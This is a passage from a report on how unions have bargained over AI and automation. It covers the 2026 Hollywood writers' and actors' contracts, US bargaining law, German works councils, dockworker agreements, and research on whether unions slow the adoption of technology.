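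AI may have mattered more since then. Los Angeles lost another 16% of its shoot days in 2025, when video generators were becoming good enough for advertisements and some effects shots. But employment statistics don't record why a producer never offered a job, and a commercial that someone generated instead of filming looks the same in FilmLA's figures as one that moved to Mexico or never went ahead. AI's share of the recent losses is therefore unknown, and it could be rising quickly.

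The contracts can't do much if a show is never made, whatever the reason, because staffing minimums, fees for digital replicas and the rule on AI-written drafts apply only once a studio has a production under way.

### Health insurance in the 2026 round

The writers' health fund shows how lost jobs can weaken a union that has kept its contract intact. The Writers Guild of America estimates that a writer must earn nearly $190,000 a year for the companies' contributions to cover the average cost of that writer's insurance. Many writers qualify for coverage on far less. When jobs disappear, the fund collects less, and more writers stay insured between jobs by using saved points, which bring in no money. The price of care within the plan's network had also been rising by 13% a year since 2019.

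The union expects the 2026 contract to add at least $321 million to the fund over four years. The companies will supply $280 million of that, and the rest will come from money set aside for parental leave. In 2017, the last time the union sought a rescue for the fund, it won a projected $66 million over three years.

Writers paid for some of this themselves. Most minimums rose by only 1.5% in the first year, half the raise the actors got. In January 2027, the most a writer can owe in a year for in-network care will rise from $1,000 to $2,500. Writers who qualify for coverage have been getting at least one point a year toward insurance between jobs, but from 2027 they will need to earn $200,000 to get any. Ten points used to cover a full year in the main plan and will soon cover seven and a half months, though they will still cover a full year in a new plan with fewer doctors. A writer earning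 $60,000 will still have insurance while working but will no longer get points for the gaps between jobs, which have become more common as the industry has shrunk.

### Why nobody struck in 2026

The studios had asked the writers for a five-year contract and settled for four, according to Broadcast's *More than 90% of writers’ guild vote in favour of new contract* (2026). Members approved it by 4,282 votes to 456. In all, 4,738 of the union's more than 11,000 members voted, compared with roughly 9,000 on the deal that ended the 2023 strike.

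The actors also settled quickly. They resumed talks on April 27 and had an agreement by May 2, according to AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026). Screen Daily (2026) put the turnout in their vote at 19.3%.

One explanation is that the strikes of 2023 had made another strike unnecessary. Sean Astin, SAG-AFTRA's president, came close to this view in the union's magazine when he called the agreement very strong and said it "builds on the gains" of 2023. The unions already had consent requirements for replicas and full pay for rewriting a machine's draft, and the studios did not try to take these back. Both sides also remembered their losses from the 2023 strikes.

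The other explanation is that the unions were too weak to strike. Michele Mulroney, president of WGA West, did not say this, and she presented the contract as a success. But Broadcast reported her saying that writers had won it "in the face of industry contraction and runaway healthcare cost inflation". A strike would have stopped most contributions to the fund that the union was trying to save. Many members had also worked little since the last strike and could not have gone without pay for another five months.

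The turnout fits both explanations, because contented members, discouraged members and people who have left the business may all ignore a ballot on a deal that is sure to pass. A strike authorization vote would better measure how willing members are to walk out.

The terms are more informative. The studios presumably still took the threat of a strike seriously, since they would otherwise have had little reason to put $280 million into the writers' health fund or to pay the actors for a fourth year of labor peace. But neither union got a payment for AI training, the actors did not get their tax on synthetic performers, and the writers accepted a smaller raise and worse insurance. The unions could keep their AI protections without a fight because of what they had gained in 2023, but the shortage of work better explains why they won so little money to go with them.

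## Which lessons carry over to other workers

Union contracts covered only 11.2% of American employees in 2025, and 6.8% of those in private companies, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026). Most people whose jobs AI may change therefore have no union to bargain for them. Those who have one may still lack the advantages that musicians, actors and writers have had.

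### Where the leverage came from

The creative unions did best when several of these conditions held at once:

- nearly all the workers whom employers wanted belonged to the union;
- a few large employers signed the same agreement;
- the public could recognize individual members;
- the best-paid members struck along with everyone else;
- customers noticed quickly when the work stopped;
- the machine needed new work from the members.

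No single condition was enough. Theater musicians in 1926 were well organized, but the studios needed very few of them to record soundtracks. Having few employers can also hurt a union, as it did when the big theater chains could afford to wait out local strikes. AI models trained on old work are reducing the need for new work in every creative trade.

Membership across a whole occupation is a poor guide to how much of the important work a union controls. Unionstats' *Union Membership, Coverage, Density and Employment by Occupation*, compiled from the government's household survey, reports that 16.2% of actors were union members in 2024, compared with 17.7% of registered nurses. The survey reached only 22 actors, so the figure is rough. But even an accurate figure would include actors who work outside Hollywood, whereas almost all the experienced screen actors a studio could hire belong to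 SAG-AFTRA.

### Call centers, software and hospitals

The coverage percentages in this table are Unionstats' figures for 2024, and the other entries are rough judgments.

| Condition | Film actors and writers | Call-center staff | Software developers | Nurses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | High on major productions | 4.8% | 1.9% | 19.7% |
| Few employers, one agreement | Yes | No | No | Rarely; usually one hospital or chain |
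| Members the public recognizes | Stars | No | Hardly any | No |
| Best-paid members strike too | Yes | Sometimes | No | Doctors usually don't |
| Customers notice a stoppage | After weeks or months | Within hours | Slowly | Immediately |
| AI needs their new work | Less than it did | Less than it did | Less than it did | For physical care, AI is no substitute |

Call-center staff are in the weakest position. Chatbots and voice software can answer routine questions about bills, orders and passwords, and pass the difficult ones to a person. Companies can train this software on recordings of their own staff, so the staff help build their own replacement, much as Petrillo said musicians did. But musicians could refuse to make records, and call-center staff can't keep their jobs if they refuse to have their calls recorded. Companies can also send the work abroad.

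Some call-center staff can gain bargaining power from colleagues who are harder to replace. In 2016, about 40,000 technicians and call-center staff at the phone company Verizon struck together for about six weeks, and the company agreed to add 1,300 call-center jobs. Actors and stagehands gave similar support to Broadway's musicians in 2003.

For decades, software developers were scarce enough to bargain individually, so few saw a reason to organize, and the most sought-after engineers have no tradition of striking for the rest. AI agents can now often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A strike would also take a long time to hurt employers, because existing software keeps running.

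Even without a union contract, developers have occasionally influenced how their employers use AI. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, in which the company helped the Pentagon use AI to analyze drone video, and Google decided not to renew its contract with the Pentagon. The employees had this influence partly because Google would have struggled to replace them. Their influence weakens as AI writes more of the code.

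Nurses are much better placed, though mostly for a reason that didn't help the creative unions. AI can draft a nurse's notes or warn that a patient is getting worse, but it can't turn the patient over or insert a drip, and the law reserves many tasks for people with a license. The bigger risk for now is that hospitals will give each nurse more patients because software monitors the patients, or expect nurses to follow its recommendations against their own judgment.

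California has limited the first risk by law since 2004. Hospitals there must have at least one nurse for every two patients in intensive care and one for every five on an ordinary medical ward. The rule works like an orchestra minimum on Broadway, but it also protects nurses without a union. Nurses' strikes are less powerful than they appear in the table, because a union must give a hospital ten days' notice, which is enough time to fly in temporary replacements.

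### When an American employer has to bargain

Even a unionized employer may not have to negotiate before adopting a machine. American law requires it to bargain over wages, hours and other terms of employment, and two Supreme Court cases define how far this duty extends to business decisions.

In *Fibreboard* (1964), a manufacturer dismissed its union maintenance workers and hired a contractor to do the same work in the same plant. The Supreme Court ruled that the company should have bargained with the union first. The company had only replaced one group of workers with another, without investing capital or changing its business, and the union might have offered to match the savings. Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the result but thought employers could make some decisions alone, including the decision to invest in labor-saving machinery.

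In *First National Maintenance* (1981), a cleaning company quarreled with a nursing home over its fee, ended the contract and dismissed the 35 people who worked there. The Court held that the company had to bargain over the effects of ending the contract, such as severance pay, but not over the decision itself. An employer must bargain over decisions of this kind only if the benefit to labor relations outweighs the burden on the business. In a footnote, the Court declined to say how this test applied to automation.

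Suppose an insurer with a unionized call center wants to use AI. If it subscribes to an outside company's chatbot to handle calls its staff now take, the union can argue that the chatbot replaces them just as the contractor replaced workers in *Fibreboard*. If the insurer spends heavily on its own system and reorganizes the business around it, the insurer has the better argument, and the union may get to bargain only over the effects of the change. If the insurer wants software to listen to calls and grade the staff, it probably has to bargain, because the National Labor Relations Board has treated hidden cameras at work as a condition of employment.

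A union that can bargain only over effects has little to trade, since the employer has already made the decision. Even an employer that must bargain over the decision itself can usually go ahead if it bargains honestly and reaches a deadlock. Many contracts also contain a management-rights clause, and by agreeing to one the union may have given up its right to bargain altogether. A notice-and-bargain clause is worth more than it first appears because it settles in advance that the employer must talk. Politico's journalists won their arbitration on the basis of such a clause.

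### Works councils

German employers face a stronger duty. In any workplace with at least five permanent employees, the staff can elect a works council, a committee that represents everyone there and is legally separate from a union. *Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025) reports that councils covered 41% of German workers in 2015. The share was 9% in the smallest eligible workplaces and 89% in those with more than 500 employees.

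A council's power depends on what the technology does. A German employer needs the council's agreement to introduce software that can monitor people's behavior or performance. If they can't agree, the employer has to wait for a conciliation board to decide, whereas an American employer that reaches a deadlock can introduce the software anyway. But the council has only a right to information and consultation over the decision to invest in AI. In larger firms it can also demand a "social plan" that compensates people who lose their jobs. Since 2021 the law has expressly mentioned AI and entitled the council to an outside expert at the employer's expense.

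Councils have less control when staff use AI on their own. In January 2024, a Hamburg labor court refused to stop a company from letting employees use ChatGPT through private accounts in a web browser. The employer couldn't see what employees did there, so it was not monitoring them.

It is too early to know how well this system works for AI. Friedrich and Kagerl (2026) report in *Künstliche Intelligenz in deutschen Betrieben* that the share of German workplaces using generative AI rose from 5% in 2023 to 24% in 2025, so councils have evidently not kept it out. In *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace*, a survey from Berlin's Weizenbaum Institute, three-quarters of managers and two-thirds of council members saw productivity gains, but only a minority of companies had used them to cut staff. Councils may have helped prevent cuts, or the companies may not have made them yet. The Oxford Internet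 Institute, which is starting a project on the subject, calls the influence of worker voice on AI largely unstudied.

### Dockworkers

Dockworkers' unions have won some of the best terms on automation in the United States, even though dockworkers have no stars and shippers don't care who unloads a container. They won these terms because a closed port stops other businesses within days and their employers can't move the port.

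The West Coast longshore union, led by Harry Bridges, accepted mechanization in exchange for money and job security. By the late 1950s, its rules set the size of work gangs, limited the weight of each load and required dockworkers to repack cargo that truck drivers had already stacked. The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement of 1960 let employers drop most of these rules and bring in machines. Employers paid $29 million into a fund over five and a half years. A man who retired at 65 after 25 years of service received $7,920. Fully registered men could not lose their jobs to the new methods. If machines left them short of work, the fund guaranteed them 35 hours' pay a week, but the guarantee did not cover a slump in trade.

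Because trade grew, the men hardly needed the guarantee. The employers saved several times what they had paid, so the union settled for too little, as the screen actors did with home video. It also protected its registered members better than the casual workers below them. In 1971 the union struck for 134 days, partly because containers had allowed employers to move packing work away from the docks. But the men who held registered jobs in 1960 kept them or retired with money, and theater musicians got nothing comparable.

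The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represents dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts, at first declared that it would accept neither automation nor semi-automation, according to The Maritime Executive. In October 2024, 45,000 of its members struck for three days and went back after winning a 62% raise over six years, from $39 to $63 an hour at the top of the scale, according to Fortune (2025). The two sides postponed negotiating over automation until January. In December, Donald Trump, then president-elect, sided with the union, writing that the money saved by automation was "nowhere near" the harm to workers, as Transport Topics' *Port Strike Averted as Dockworkers Ratify New Contract* reported.

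The final contract, which runs until September 2030, is a compromise. Employers may not convert existing terminals to full automation, but they may bring in semi-automated equipment supervised by joint committees, according to WSWS (2025), a socialist website that opposed the deal. The law firm Husch Blackwell (2025) reports that this equipment can include rail-mounted cranes. FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports* adds that employers must tie new equipment to guarantees of union jobs. The ILA's president, Harold Daggett, overstated the contract's terms when he claimed full protection against automation.

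The ILA also has a levy that has lasted. The Federal Maritime Commission's *USMX-ILA Master Contract Memorandum of Settlement*, a list of the parties' filings, shows that the assessment employers paid rose from $5.10 to $5.45 per ton of cargo in 2018. In 2014 the parties cut the rate to 55 cents for Caribbean cargo at certain southern ports, presumably because that cargo could go elsewhere. Petrillo, by contrast, kept his television levy at 5% while the work went abroad.

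Two of the dockworkers' advantages are rare among people who work at computers. First, automating a terminal takes years of planning and a great deal of money, so the union can see it coming and bargain before it happens, while a company can replace a call center's software in weeks. Second, cargo for New York has to land near New York, but a company can send insurance claims to workers in any country with an internet connection.

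### Whether unions slow automation

Employers often argue that union rules keep new technology out. The most detailed evidence on this comes from Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, who studied German plants that installed robots for the first time between 2015 and 2018. They matched each production worker in these plants with a similar worker in a plant without robots and compared the two over the next three years, separately for plants with and without works councils. Their records covered 17,721 workers in 718 plants.

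| Outcome | Difference associated with a works council |
|---|---|
| Existing workers who stayed at the plant | About 4 percentage points more |
| Employment of workers aged 55 and over, at any employer | About 2 points higher |
| Pay of workers in routine manual jobs | About 3.5% higher, because they avoided pay cuts |
| Share of workers trained while the robots arrived | 14.5 points higher, against about 5 beforehand |
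| Productivity after the robots arrived | About 30% higher, against 12% beforehand |

Plants with councils were as likely as others to adopt robots, and they chose more of the large, productive robots that work behind safety fences. Findeisen and colleagues think councils make layoffs more expensive, so managers skip projects that would cut jobs for little gain. That is plausible, but the training and productivity figures come from a simpler comparison of a few hundred plants, and better-run companies may be more likely to have both councils and good robots.

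The protection disappeared where workers were scarce, because employers there kept their staff anyway. The councils also mainly helped people who already had jobs. Plants with councils hired fewer people when the robots arrived, and their total employment grew no faster than at plants without councils.

*Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2023) looked at more than 20,000 European workplaces and found that those with employee representatives used more advanced technology. The data come from a single point in time, so they don't show whether representation encourages the use of technology or whether modern firms are more likely to have representatives.

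American research is less encouraging. Economists there compare workplaces where a union narrowly won an election with those where it narrowly lost, since chance largely decides such close votes. Three years after a narrow union win, companies had 8.7% fewer patents, and those patents were of lower quality. They had also cut research spending and moved some of the work to other states. Data on about 27,000 elections between 1981 and 2005 suggest that a union does the most damage to a workplace when the company can move production elsewhere and was hostile to the union from the start.

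These findings conflict less than they seem to. Patent counts measure invention, while robot counts measure the use of machines that somebody else invented. A works council, unlike an American union, can't strike or negotiate the general level of pay. A German company that moves work to another large plant will also probably find a council there, while an American company can often avoid the union by moving to another state. Where employers can easily move work beyond a union's reach, the union may drive investment away, and where moving is hard, worker representation seems to change what employers invest in. The studios' production abroad and the publishers' recording sessions in Cologne fit this pattern.

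None of this research settles whether unions are good for workers as a whole. Huetsch argues that unions make firms adjust through hiring instead of layoffs, which shifts the harm from automation from older workers to young people looking for a first job. Firms that expect to automate may also start shrinking early. The actors' and writers' minimums could have the same effect if studios keep paying established members in full but hire fewer newcomers.

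Automation can also weaken unions even if they don't lose any negotiations. Using data from 15 western European countries between 2002 and 2018, Anelli and co-authors found that union membership fell in regions more exposed to robots. It fell because employment moved to industries that already had fewer unions, not because members left their unions in the automating industries.

### AI clauses in other contracts

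No complete count of AI clauses exists, but unions have been adding them quickly. The NewsGuild had them in 85 to 90 contracts by July 2026, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026). An earlier count by its parent union, CWA, was 58. In Europe, 20% of service-sector unions had an agreement that dealt with AI and another 42% were in talks or negotiations, according to figures from the EU agency Eurofound reported in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026).

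DAIR's *Contract Language* describes a broader American inventory by Lisa Kresge of the UC Berkeley Labor Center. Kresge reviewed more than 500 contracts and collected provisions on workplace technology from more than 175, or roughly a third. The count includes provisions on older technology, and the 500 contracts may not be typical of union contracts.

Most of these clauses regulate how an employer introduces AI rather than forbid it. The most common terms are advance notice, a duty to discuss, human review of the output, and retraining. Contracts at Microsoft require the company to tell the union when AI affects members' work. *Unions and the Political Economy of Automation* (Parker, 2022) describes how hotel and casino workers in Las Vegas authorized a strike but then accepted a similar package of notice and retraining. Rotterdam's dockworkers, by contrast, struck to slow automation. Firm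 job guarantees seem to be much rarer outside the docks.

Even modest clauses may help. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) reports a 2025 survey of about 1,400 union members. After adjusting for sector and union, members whose contracts dealt with automated management rated their understanding of it about half a point higher on a five-point scale, and their say in how it was used about three-quarters of a point higher. But local branches that are good at winning such clauses are probably also good at keeping members informed, so the clauses may not explain the whole difference.

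### A model or an exception

Molly Kinder, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, argued in 2024 that the screenwriters' victory over AI mattered for all workers. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* similarly concludes from their 2023 agreement that a union can protect a job without stopping its members from using the technology. Jon Schleuss, the NewsGuild's president, told Axios that "AI is something we can negotiate."

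The weakest assumption here is that other unions could copy the terms. The writers' contract already set separate rates for screenplays and rewrites, and their rule on machine-written drafts builds on those rates. A customer service contract has no separate rate for answering a question that a chatbot has already tried to answer. The union could demand one, but it would have no existing rates to build on and much less power to strike. A rule that sets the number of people on a shift, as on Broadway or in California's hospitals, would be easier to copy.

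Kinder and three Brookings colleagues also made the best case for treating Hollywood as an exception. Later in 2024, they pointed out that the industries most exposed to generative AI have some of the lowest rates of union membership. Government figures for 2025 put membership at 0.8% in finance, 1.2% in insurance and 1.3% in professional and technical services, compared with 11% in film and sound recording.

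This argument is weakest if it assumes that workers can benefit only from contracts they sign themselves. California gave nonunion performers some of the consent rights that actors had won in their contract. Former Federal Trade Commission member Alvaro Bedoya told Axios that other union rules on AI could easily become federal policy if Congress had the will. SAG-AFTRA has been working toward such a policy through the AFL-CIO, a federation of 65 unions with nearly 15 million members, which elected Sean Astin a vice president in June 2026 (SAG-AFTRA, 2026).

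Politicians may still find actors easier to help than other workers. The AI plan that President Trump announced in March 2026 called for protecting people's names, images and likenesses, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026). The plan also asked Congress to override state AI regulation, the most likely source of protection for a claims clerk without a union.
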